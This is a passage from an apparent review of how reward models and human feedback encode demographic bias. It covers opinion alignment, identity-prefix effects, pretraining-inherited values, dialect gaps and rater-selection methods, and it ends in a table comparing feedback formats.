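Elle compared seven reward models with the opinions of different groups of people. One source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The other was PRISM. Elle had each reward model score every answer option, then used exponentials to convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The alignment between a reward model and a group is:

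$$\text{alignment} = \text{average over questions of } \left(1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

D is the distance between the two sets of percentages and D_max is the largest distance possible, so an alignment of 1 is a perfect match. When the options have an order, D measures how far opinions would have to move to match. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first and second of four options, which run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the reward model splits evenly between the second and third. Everyone in the group would have to move one step out of a possible three, so the alignment is 0.67.

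The level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 for PRISM participants as a whole. The order of the groups was more stable. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). People from the American South with less formal education ranked highest. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly.

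These rankings may partly reflect how divided each group is internally. The conversion turns a small score gap into a nearly even split. For example, a gap of 0.1 becomes about 52% to 48%. A reward model that barely distinguishes the options will look like an evenly divided public, and will seem closest to the groups whose members disagree most with one another. Groups with strong shared views, which may include people with extreme politics, will seem far away. Measuring each group's distance from an even split would show how much of the ranking this explains.

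Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided the conversion by using people's ratings of actual answers. They checked how often nine reward models put two answers in the same order as the PRISM participant who had rated them. They then compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement:

| Characteristic | Gap in agreement across the nine reward models | Reward models with a significant difference |
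|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points | 4 |

The widest gaps are not the most certain, because PRISM includes few followers of some religions and agreement in a small group varies more by chance. For one reward model, a gap of 10.1 points between religious groups was not statistically significant. PRISM participants also chose their own topics, so a group may have low agreement because its members compared answers that were nearly equal, or rated them less consistently. The differences are real for these conversations, but they could arise even if a reward model treated everyone's values alike.

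### Stereotypes and attempts at steering

Elle used two older tests, BBQ and StereoSet, to look for stereotypes. In one BBQ question, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the reward model scores three answers about who planted the bomb. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds that the Christian confessed. Each StereoSet item has a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and one unrelated to the subject.

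The seven reward models had no common pattern of bias. On BBQ, two tended to favour the stereotyped answer and two favoured "unknown". UltraRM did well on BBQ but consistently favoured stereotypes on StereoSet, so passing one bias test is weak evidence that a reward model will pass another. Three reward models showed little preference among StereoSet's options, including the irrelevant ones. They may have been too weak to process the question correctly, in which case their lack of a stereotyped preference is not evidence of fairness.

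Elle then tried to align the scores with particular groups by adding information to the prompt. One method added a short description of a person, another told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and the third added a survey question about identity with the answer filled in. None worked reliably. The effect sizes were between 0.064 and 0.148, and in most cases alignment was better without the addition. The additions also made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped sentences.

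Elle collected most of this data in the third quarter of 2024, on reward models from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Fein and colleagues found that the newer reward models they tested favoured the styles of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers, as well as having problems with length and flattery.

### Naming a race or gender

Elle's steering failed to match the scores to a group's opinions, but a short statement of identity can still change the scores a great deal. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I am a woman." in front of otherwise identical answers. They trained most of their reward models on Reddit discussions, counting the comment with more upvotes as the preferred answer.

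In the legal advice data, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored an answer that began "I am a woman." higher than the same answer without it in 98.8% of cases. It scored "I am a woman." higher than "I am a man." about 90% of the time. These percentages exaggerate the strength of the bias, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus decides every comparison.

Kumar and colleagues measured the strength of this effect by adding the sentence only to the worse of two different answers. Accuracy fell from 79% to 61%, so the bonus was often large enough to outweigh the difference in quality. Adding "I am black." to the worse answer lowered accuracy by 15 points. In another subreddit, about human resources, adding "I am a man." to the better answer and "I am a woman." to the worse one lowered accuracy to 47%, slightly below chance.

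The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data favoured women over men and Black people over white people, and they scored answers with no statement of identity lowest. Reward models trained on Anthropic-HH scored answers with no statement about as high as any others or higher, and they scored "I am white." above "I am black." Kumar and colleagues suggest that human-like statements looked out of place in Anthropic-HH because its answers come from machines. Chatbots seldom begin an answer by stating a race or gender, so the test is better evidence of what can change a reward model's scores than of how often such changes occur in use.

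#### Identity in the user's prompt

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompt and kept the answer the same, because a user is more likely than a chatbot to mention their race or gender. It used 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "black" or "white", on subjects where the difference should not matter, such as cooking instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model, scored the identical answer higher with the white version of the prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and with the male version in 73.8%.

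Most of this difference would never reach the policy. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that applies to every answer under the white prompt cancels out. What matters is whether the change of prompt favours some answers more than others. Demir and colleagues checked this by separating the answers according to the prompt for which a model had written them:

| | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt | Constant part | Part that affects training |
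|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.331 | +0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender | +0.379 | +0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The first two columns show how much an answer's score rose under the white or male prompt. The constant part is the average of the two columns, and the remaining part is half the difference between them. The remaining part is a bonus for answers that suit the identity in the prompt, even though none of these answers contained the words that changed between prompts.

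A low β can magnify the effect of this seemingly small bonus. Suppose a policy would otherwise write two types of answer equally often, one typical of white prompts and one typical of black prompts. Under the ideal formula with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.09 makes the policy write the first type about 71% of the time for a white prompt and 29% for a black one. With β at 0.5, the split is only about 54% to 46%. These figures are calculated from average scores, and effects in finished models need separate measurement.

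### What reward models inherit from pretraining

These biases could come from the ratings or from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated how much of the base model's bias remains after it is trained into a reward model. They built on an earlier observation about two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

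Christian and colleagues extended the test to 10 reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency, or individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, or relationships ("family", "friendship"). For the best thing, reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did. This pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43. The ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma reward models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama reward models.

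The same difference was present before the reward models existed. In the probabilities they give to each word, Llama 3.2 3B favoured agency and Gemma 2 2B favoured communion. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the pretrained versions.

They also compared the language models without using a dictionary, by treating the difference between two models as if training had caused it. If training had turned Gemma into Llama, the formula for the ideal policy could be run backwards to find the reward responsible, which is proportional to ln(q/p). Here p is the probability of a word under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Very rare words can have extreme ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted each ratio by the word's average probability:

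$$\text{score} = \frac{p+q}{2} \times \ln\frac{q}{p}$$

Of more than 85,000 word fragments, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

#### Training on identical ratings

To test whether ratings can remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In one experiment, they used about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and examined each reward model every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models' rankings of agency and communion words narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. Both models' rankings then stabilized with more than half of training left, and the gap never closed.

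Another experiment used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the researchers concluded that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. The choice of collection made little difference.

Even that amount was not enough for a third language model, Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama did not shrink at all during training on Skywork. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because they were trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

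Christian and colleagues started their training runs from the instruction-following versions of Llama and Gemma, so earlier feedback at Meta and Google may have contributed to the gap. It can't be the whole cause, because the pretrained versions differed in the same way. A more important limit is that the experiments compare reward models with each other and not with people, so they show that Llama and Gemma lead to different values, but not which is closer to what raters want. The tests also mainly use single words, and the researchers' own reward models were small.

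### How much can be blamed on raters

Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, attributed the bias mainly to the preference data. Before any preference training, each language model they tested had its own pattern of choices between answers. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on Reddit data, the reward models built on them favoured the same identities as each other.

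The data seems to have set the direction of the bias in their results, but its strength depended partly on the base model. With the same legal advice data, statements about gender changed the accuracy of the Llama 2 7B reward model by an average of 5 points and that of the GPT-J 6B reward model by 14.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Christian and colleagues) | Comparisons and training settings | Different values, which more data reduced but often did not remove |
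| Base model (Kumar and colleagues) | Comparisons | Same direction of bias, different strength |
| Comparisons (Kumar and colleagues) | Base models | Direction of racial bias reversed |
| Comparisons (Li, Fang and colleagues) | Base model | Different gaps between groups of users |

The last row covers two public reward models built on Mistral 7B. The gap in agreement between religious groups was 14.9 points for one model and 9.9 for the other, and the gap between locations was 8.1 and 5.1 points, respectively.

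These results are compatible if ratings override pretraining only on subjects that the ratings cover. Reddit users often describe themselves when they give advice, so the votes may contain a strong signal about self-descriptions. Few comparisons involve whether freedom matters more than love, so the base model's associations on that subject would remain largely in place. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by counting how many comparisons cover each subject.

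Even a bias that clearly comes from the comparisons may not come from the raters. Comparisons also reflect who wrote the prompts and which answers were available to choose from. When Kumar and colleagues switched from Reddit to Anthropic-HH, they changed the raters, the topics and the source of the answers at the same time. The rating task also differed, since Reddit users vote on comments while paid raters follow guidelines.

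For the same reason, the dialect and opinion results can't separate the effect of raters from the effect of pretraining. The reward models tested differed in both their base models and their data. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the preference datasets they examined, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy even if no rater disliked the dialect.

To measure the raters' effect directly, researchers would have two groups of raters judge the same answers to the same prompts, then train identical reward models on each group's choices. Any consistent difference between the reward models would come from the raters. None of these studies did this, so they can't establish how much of a reward model's bias comes from raters. Raters can't be the only cause, because identical ratings produce different reward models. Pretraining can't be the only cause either, because the same base model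 acquires different biases from different comparisons. Replacing the raters with a more representative group could therefore leave a bias in place if it comes from the base model and the new comparisons don't involve it.

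## Unfair behaviour measured in trained models

A biased reward model does not always produce a biased chatbot. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, describe a clear case of this in Starling, an open chatbot whose developers also released its reward model. They collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score 181 countries as the answer to each. On average, it rated the United States above 99.4% of the others. Its ranking of the countries in two Gallup polls closely matched Americans' opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 one.

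Ryan and colleagues also ranked the countries by the probability that the chatbot trained with that reward model assigned to each answer. This ranking had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled that of Mistral 7B, the base model from which Starling came. Under the ideal formula for the policy, a reward changes the answers to every prompt, but actual training adjusts the policy only on the prompts that developers choose. Ryan and colleagues suggest that a reward has little influence on subjects those prompts leave out.

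Researchers therefore have to test finished models as well. Many compare a model before and after training on feedback, which shows what the whole process changed but not which part caused the change. Changing only the raters gives much better evidence of how raters affect the model.

### American opinions before and after feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to survey questions. For this purpose they built OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer option, then calculated the model's alignment with 60 groups of Americans. Their measure of alignment, which Elle later adapted for reward models, equals 1 for a perfect match.

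| Group | OpenAI, base model (davinci) | OpenAI, after feedback (text-davinci-003) | AI21, base model (j1-grande) | AI21, after feedback (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

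OpenAI's base model expressed opinions closer to those of poorer Americans than to those of richer ones, while its feedback-trained model was closer to richer Americans. The base model was also about equally close to liberals and to very conservative people, but the feedback-trained model was 0.06 closer to liberals. AI21's models shifted in the same directions, but half as much on politics and a fifth as much on income. The political and economic effects of training on feedback evidently depend on how a developer does it.

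A larger change in the OpenAI figures was the feedback-trained model's move away from every group. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it approved of Joe Biden with over 99% certainty. The alignment measure penalises such certainty heavily. Suppose 60% of a group approve of a politician and 40% disapprove. A model that splits evenly between the two answers has an alignment of 0.90 with the group, while one that approves with 99% certainty has an alignment of only 0.61, although it agrees with the majority. Preference collapse would produce this kind of concentration, but Santurkar and colleagues did not test what caused it.

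The concentration also makes the shift between groups harder to interpret. The move from poorer to richer Americans could reflect how divided each group is, as could part of the result for Elle's reward models. The evidence for the political shift is stronger, because Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models with each political group's most common answers on contentious topics. The feedback-trained model had converged on the answers typical of liberals and moderates. But it was closest to conservatives on religion, so "liberal" describes its answers on average, not on every subject.

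#### The resemblance to the raters

OpenAI's later models best matched the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthy groups. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups somewhat resembled the contractors who trained InstructGPT, most of whom were young and had a degree. They warned against concluding that the models had absorbed those contractors' opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed what data or raters it used for its commercial models.

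There are other reasons to doubt that the feedback caused the shift. Few of the InstructGPT contractors whose backgrounds are known were American, so they are an unlikely source of wealthy Americans' opinions. Written guidelines and example answers could also have shifted the models. The developers disclosed little about how they built each version, so a base model and its feedback-trained counterpart may differ in more than the feedback. The reward models that Elle tested on the same kind of questions leaned the opposite way, closest to Southerners with less education, although they came from other developers.

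All nine models poorly represented widowed people, people aged 65 and over, and people who often attend religious services. Four of the nine had received no feedback training, so this gap clearly began before that stage. Few of InstructGPT's raters were over 65, so the rater pool may have done nothing to close it.

Users could not easily correct the mismatch themselves. Santurkar and colleagues asked models 500 contentious questions, telling them to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Democrats. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the named group, but the improvement was about the same for every group, so the groups that had been badly represented were still represented worse than the others.

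### A gap between English dialects

Survey questions show whose opinions a model resembles, but not whether it works equally well for everyone. Ryan and colleagues tested this with recordings of a guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gives hints about a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked a language model to supply the word.

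They tested four open chat models and the base models behind them. For three of the four, they also had the version from halfway through training, after the model had learned to imitate example answers and before it had trained on preferences. This made it possible to see when a gap appeared. Mistral 7B guessed about 8% of the words in every dialect before any of this training. Two developers then trained it to imitate different sets of example answers, with these results:

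| Version after imitation training | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| OpenChat | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

Accuracy in the word-guessing games rose for every dialect, but it rose most for American English. Mistral SFT guessed the word in about 37% of American games and 23% of Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one percentage point to as much as 17.1.

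Almost all of that growth came from imitating example answers. Preference training then turned Mistral SFT into the chatbot Zephyr and OpenChat into Starling. It significantly improved only the American results in Zephyr and did not significantly change any of the three in Starling.

The preferences used to train Zephyr, Starling and a third chatbot, Tülu 2, also came from a machine, GPT-4. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's choices. Its developer, Meta, did not release the version trained on example answers alone, so researchers cannot separate the human ratings' effect on any gap from that of the example answers.

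Li and colleagues, who later measured how well reward models agree with religious and ethnic groups, credit Ryan and colleagues with showing that RLHF adds geographic bias to language models. Ryan and colleagues' results do show geographic bias growing throughout training, but most of the dialect gap arises in a stage that uses no preference comparisons, which weakens the claim.

The small original gap also doesn't show that the base model understood all three dialects equally well, because a model that guesses 8% of the words can barely play the game in any dialect. Learning to follow instructions may have exposed a difference that was already there because the web contains more American English. The speakers in each country also played their own games, and some sets of hints may have been harder than others. Mire and colleagues avoided that problem in their study of reward models by translating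 the same text into another dialect, although the resulting sentences were artificial. However, the gap has the same practical effect on an Indian user wherever it began.

### Other languages and other countries

Training that favoured American English still often improved models' reading comprehension in other languages. Ryan and colleagues tested reading comprehension in nine languages, including Arabic, Korean and Swahili. On a multiple-choice test, scores improved significantly in most languages and fell significantly in none. On a test that required finding the answer in a passage, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six of the nine.

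The example answers seem to explain the difference. About 13% of Tülu 2's were in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to train it on English, while Zephyr's were 99.9% English. All four chat models became worse at finding answers in Bengali, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. Tülu 2's examples included 71 in Bengali, out of more than a million, and Zephyr's included none. A small amount of text in a language can therefore make a large difference to its speakers, and a developer can add it without changing its raters.

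Ryan and colleagues also examined opinions in different countries, using 245 survey questions that people in all seven countries had answered. They measured how much more closely a model agreed with Americans than with people elsewhere. The figures for Llama 2 before and after chat training are typical:

| Country compared with the US | Lead of American opinions before | Lead of American opinions after |
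|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Every model began closer to Nigerian opinions than to American ones and ended closer to American ones. The shifts were a few points, much smaller than the dialect gap, but they were in the same direction for all four chat models. There was no significant change relative to German or Australian opinions.

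The models trained on GPT-4's choices also shifted, so a developer can produce this effect without hiring American raters. Human feedback may still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI had used it to train GPT-4. The example answers are another possible cause.

Li and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in rewards by having GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of various groups, then scoring the answers with a reward model. Answers from an American perspective scored −5.30 on average, compared with −5.92 for Africa, −6.06 for the Middle East and −6.10 for Latin America. Non-religious answers scored −6.33, higher than answers from any religious perspective. Christian answers scored −6.94 and Muslim answers −7.08.

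Since GPT-4o wrote all of these answers, some of the low scores may reflect clumsy caricatures rather than the views that people in those groups hold. A finished model also may not adopt its reward model's preference, as Starling showed. A direct test would be to train a chatbot with the same reward model and check whether its answers shift towards the American ones.

### Training on one group's ratings

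The most direct evidence that the identity of human raters changes a trained model's behaviour comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its experiment, with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, changed almost nothing except the raters.

The researchers had a model without the usual safety filtering answer prompts about gender. Some prompts were hostile, such as one that asked why women are "such a pain in the ass". To vary the answers, they sometimes told the model to respond as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant then rated five of the resulting 1,761 prompts and answers on a five-point scale. They rated qualities including toxicity (rude, threatening or disrespectful language) and emotional awareness (how well the answer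 recognised and considered the user's feelings).

Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did. The reported percentages make these differences sound larger than they are. Ali and colleagues write that men found the answers 18% less toxic, but the figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If 50% of women called an answer toxic, that ratio implies that about 45% of men did. Similarly, if 50% of white participants called an answer emotionally aware, the reported 44% difference implies that about 59% of Black participants did. If 50% of liberals did, the reported 27% difference implies that 56% of conservatives did.

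#### The size of the change

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train copies of seven small models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, each copy on the ratings of one group. Both groups in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

| Ratings used for training | Quality judged | Average difference between the trained models |
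|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini labelled about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware. All three differences were statistically significant with the seven models combined. Each was also specific to the quality participants had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

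These differences vary in size relative to the total effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the difference between training on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised emotional awareness by 0.083, and the difference between training on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was more than half of that. These fractions are approximate because the totals come from larger sets of ratings.

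The method of combining ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers trained on every individual rating, by 0.158 when they used the majority rating, and by only 0.039 when they kept just the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating provides more training data, which could explain some of its advantage but not all of it. Averaging the ratings leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229. Unlike a majority vote, an average keeps some of the difference between a narrow verdict and a unanimous one.

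#### How far the result can be trusted

The sample is small for this purpose. The 138 Black participants could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 answers. If the researchers matched them with 690 randomly chosen ratings from white participants, the two groups would have had only about a third of their answers in common, so the two training sets would differ in their answers as well as their raters.

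Such accidents don't favour either group on average, but they could enlarge or shrink the difference in any one experiment. Using seven models doesn't remove the problem, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. The statistical test shows that these two sets had similar effects on different models. It is weaker evidence that another 138 Black participants would produce the same result. Researchers could measure how large a difference chance alone can make by dividing the white participants at random, training on each half and comparing the results.

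Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, their agreement corrected for chance was only between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained on "women's ratings" learns an average of quite different opinions.

GPT-4o-mini decided what counted as emotional awareness, and its idea of it may be closer to that of white and liberal participants, so the scores don't show that Black or conservative participants gave worse feedback. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini and still suit Black users better. Ali and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but two experts cannot represent the groups being compared. Asking members of each group to judge the finished models would be a fairer test.

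Differences in how people use a rating scale may also contribute. Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness overall. If they had a lower threshold for rating an answer as emotionally aware, more mediocre answers may have entered training as good examples, even if they would have agreed with everyone else on which answers were best and worst.

The figures also cannot be applied directly to commercial chatbots. Ali and colleagues chose "uncensored" models, whose toxicity had more room to fall than that of a model that already answers such prompts politely. They also chose prompts on a subject where men and women might be expected to disagree. Questions about cooking or sorting a list might show no difference.

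#### Why larger tests are difficult

A larger experiment would need preference data that records who gave each rating and includes answers that differ in ways the groups care about. Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public dataset that identifies its raters and contains answers marked by gender or race, so they simulated the raters who favoured certain names. Ali and colleagues used real people but found a much smaller and noisier effect.

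*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates OpinionGPT, a model with eleven interchangeable add-ons. Its developers trained each add-on on text from a single social group, using forums such as r/AskAGerman. This changes whose writing the model imitates, whereas raters choose between existing answers. Differences between the add-ons therefore do not show what would happen if a developer replaced its raters. They are more relevant to the example answers used in training, where Ryan and colleagues found most of the dialect gap.

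### Gaps that a single comparison cannot show

Raters normally compare answers to one prompt. They can reject an openly insulting answer this way, but they would have to compare answers across prompts to see a quality-of-service gap. For example, if a chatbot misunderstands a Nigerian speaker and gives two poor answers, the rater picks the better one and can't tell from the comparison that an American with the same question would have received a good answer.

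Preference training can therefore remove visible hostility but leave unequal service in place. Such a model may look fair in any test that searches its answers for offensive language or asks it directly what it thinks of a group. The guessing game is better at detecting unequal service because it measures whether the model understands what people say, without mentioning dialect or nationality.

The same limit applies to the usual instructions for raters. Raters can follow an instruction to penalise disrespect, but they cannot penalise a difference they cannot see. Showing them matched pairs of conversations, with the same request in two dialects and the answer to each, would make the difference visible. This would no longer be an ordinary preference comparison, and the standard formulas would not apply to it.

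### Unfair rules in generated code

Unfair treatment can be explicit in a program's code. Suppose a user asks for a function that approves or rejects loan applications, with income, debts and race as inputs. The model might write a rule that deducts points from applicants of one race. A rater who reads that rule can reject the program, but one who only runs it with a typical applicant will see a sensible decision.

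A researcher can detect a rule that uses race, without asking for anyone's opinion, by running the program on two applicants who are identical except for race. Code is easier to test this way than conversation because the output is a clear approval or rejection. This test would miss a program that never uses race, which could still disadvantage one group by deducting points for certain postcodes.

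Finding such a rule does not explain why the model wrote it. The base model may have learned it from similar programs in its pretraining text. The user's instructions may have prompted it, since a model trained to be helpful could assume that every input on the list should affect the decision. Raters may also have rewarded programs like this one because they ran correctly and looked complete. Santurkar, Ryan, Ali and their colleagues did not test generated programs, so their results cannot show how much human code ratings contribute to such rules.

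The design that Ali and colleagues used for conversation would also work for code. Two groups of programmers would judge programs, some of which treat applicants unequally. Telling only one group to look for unfair rules would also show whether better instructions help.

Starling did not favour the countries that its reward model scored highest, which suggests that ratings will have little effect on the fairness of generated code if raters seldom compare programs that make decisions about people. The model's behaviour would then depend mainly on its pretraining code and the wording of the user's request, even if every rater would have objected to an unfair rule.

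## Ways to correct the feedback, and what each one costs

Correcting faulty feedback requires deciding how to treat ratings that differ from the rest. When one rater in five rejects an answer that the others like, a developer can remove the rejection as an error or keep it as an opinion. Removing it improves the data if the rater made a mistake, but damages the data if the rater sincerely disagreed.

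In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right choice depends on the raters' role. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own because they represent the public, in which case their verdict counts even if the designers find it unconvincing.

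| Role | Whom to select | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Against the designers' answers, or by agreement between raters | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | By agreement between raters | Usually the majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | By neither method | Keep the percentages |
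| Authority | A random, representative sample | By neither method | Majority rule as a starting point, perhaps with extra weight for minorities |

Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone to its designers, ask experts about drug doses, ask the community what is offensive, and give the public authority over how a model handles political controversy. A single question about which answer is more "helpful" mixes several of these matters, so he recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts, a problem Coyne leaves open.

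Existing projects have mixed the roles. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which would be useful mainly if the raters knew something the researchers didn't. Coyne also warns that a company might remove people who disagreed with its staff, then present the ratings as the public's verdict. The raters would then appear to be responsible for the model, even though the company had kept control.

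The authority role is the most open to dispute, because the company recruits the raters, writes the questions and can ignore the result. Coyne replies that organisations can bind themselves to outside decisions, as governments do when they create independent agencies. His examples of this role are research proposals, so it is unclear whether a company would accept such a limit.

### How an agreement filter removes a minority

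A 75% agreement rule suits raters who are meant to copy the designers' judgments, but if the raters are meant to represent the public, it can remove careful people and keep careless ones.

In a hypothetical pool, 80% of raters belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority. The groups prefer the same answer on 70% of pairs and opposite answers on the other 30%, which concern religion. Careful raters in both groups choose their preferred answer 95% of the time. One careless member of the majority clicks at random on 40% of pairs.

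| Rater | Agrees with the majority group's preferred answer | Repeats own choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority | 95% | 90.5% |
| Careful, minority | 68% | 90.5% |
| Careless, majority | 77% | 65% |

The 75% rule removes the whole minority but keeps the careless rater. The share of careful ratings on the religious pairs that favour the majority's answer rises from 77% to 95%. With β at 1 and a reference policy that writes both answers equally often, the minority's preferred answer falls from 23% of the output to 5%. Agreement between the remaining careful raters rises from 83% to 90.5%, so the dataset would look better by the usual measure.

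Checking whether raters make the same choice when they see the same answers again distinguishes careless raters from careful ones who disagree with the majority. It cannot show that a consistent rater is right, since someone who always picks the longer answer would also pass.

### Changing how developers collect ratings

#### Repeats and screening

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into a dataset from the start. Developers would repeat some items in later sessions, reword others, ask several questions about each quality and record who answered. They would also randomise the order of the answers, which helps catch raters who take the first acceptable option.

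Each repeat takes a judgment that could have gone to a new pair. With 50 repeats, a measured consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to flag the careless rater in the example but not to rank careful ones. Liu and colleagues' developers spent 7.8 minutes on each pair of programs, and at that rate 50 repeats would take one rater six and a half hours. Filtering also changes the labels. It changed 18.6% of them in one dataset, though that count is disputed, and there is no proof yet that the new labels train a better model.

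A change with a smaller downside is to let raters decline to choose. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can shift the answers dramatically. The developer gets fewer comparisons, but loses mainly those in which the rater saw no difference.

#### Specialists

Specialist raters are most useful on questions that most other raters get wrong. In the earlier example, a pool needed more than 20% experts before the correct answer won. A developer can reach that share on hard questions by sending only those questions to experts. If one question in ten needs an expert and experts cost four times as much as other raters, this raises the total cost by 30%, compared with 300% for using experts on every question.

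The saving depends on recognising which questions are hard. Non-experts may not know that they are missing something. Many developers, for example, saw no difference between a secure program and a vulnerable one. Letting raters skip questions outside their knowledge would help when they recognise those questions, but Google stopped encouraging this in 2024.

#### Comments, sketches and edits

A choice between two answers doesn't show what was wrong with either. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) tested more detailed forms of feedback at Apple with 21 professional designers. A language model wrote code for web pages, and each designer spent 10.5 minutes with each of four methods: ranking two pages, writing comments on one, drawing boxes on a page and attaching comments to them, and editing the page in design software.

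Training still needed preference comparisons. An edited page counted as better than the original. For comments and sketches, a language model revised the code as the designer had suggested, and the revision counted as better. Six of the researchers then judged a sample of pairs without knowing which page was supposed to win:

| Format | Items collected | Average time per item | Researchers agreed with the label |
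|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 1.5 minutes | 57.3% |
| Sketches with comments | 181 | 1.2 minutes | 63.6% |
| Direct edits | 64 | 3.4 minutes | 76.1% |

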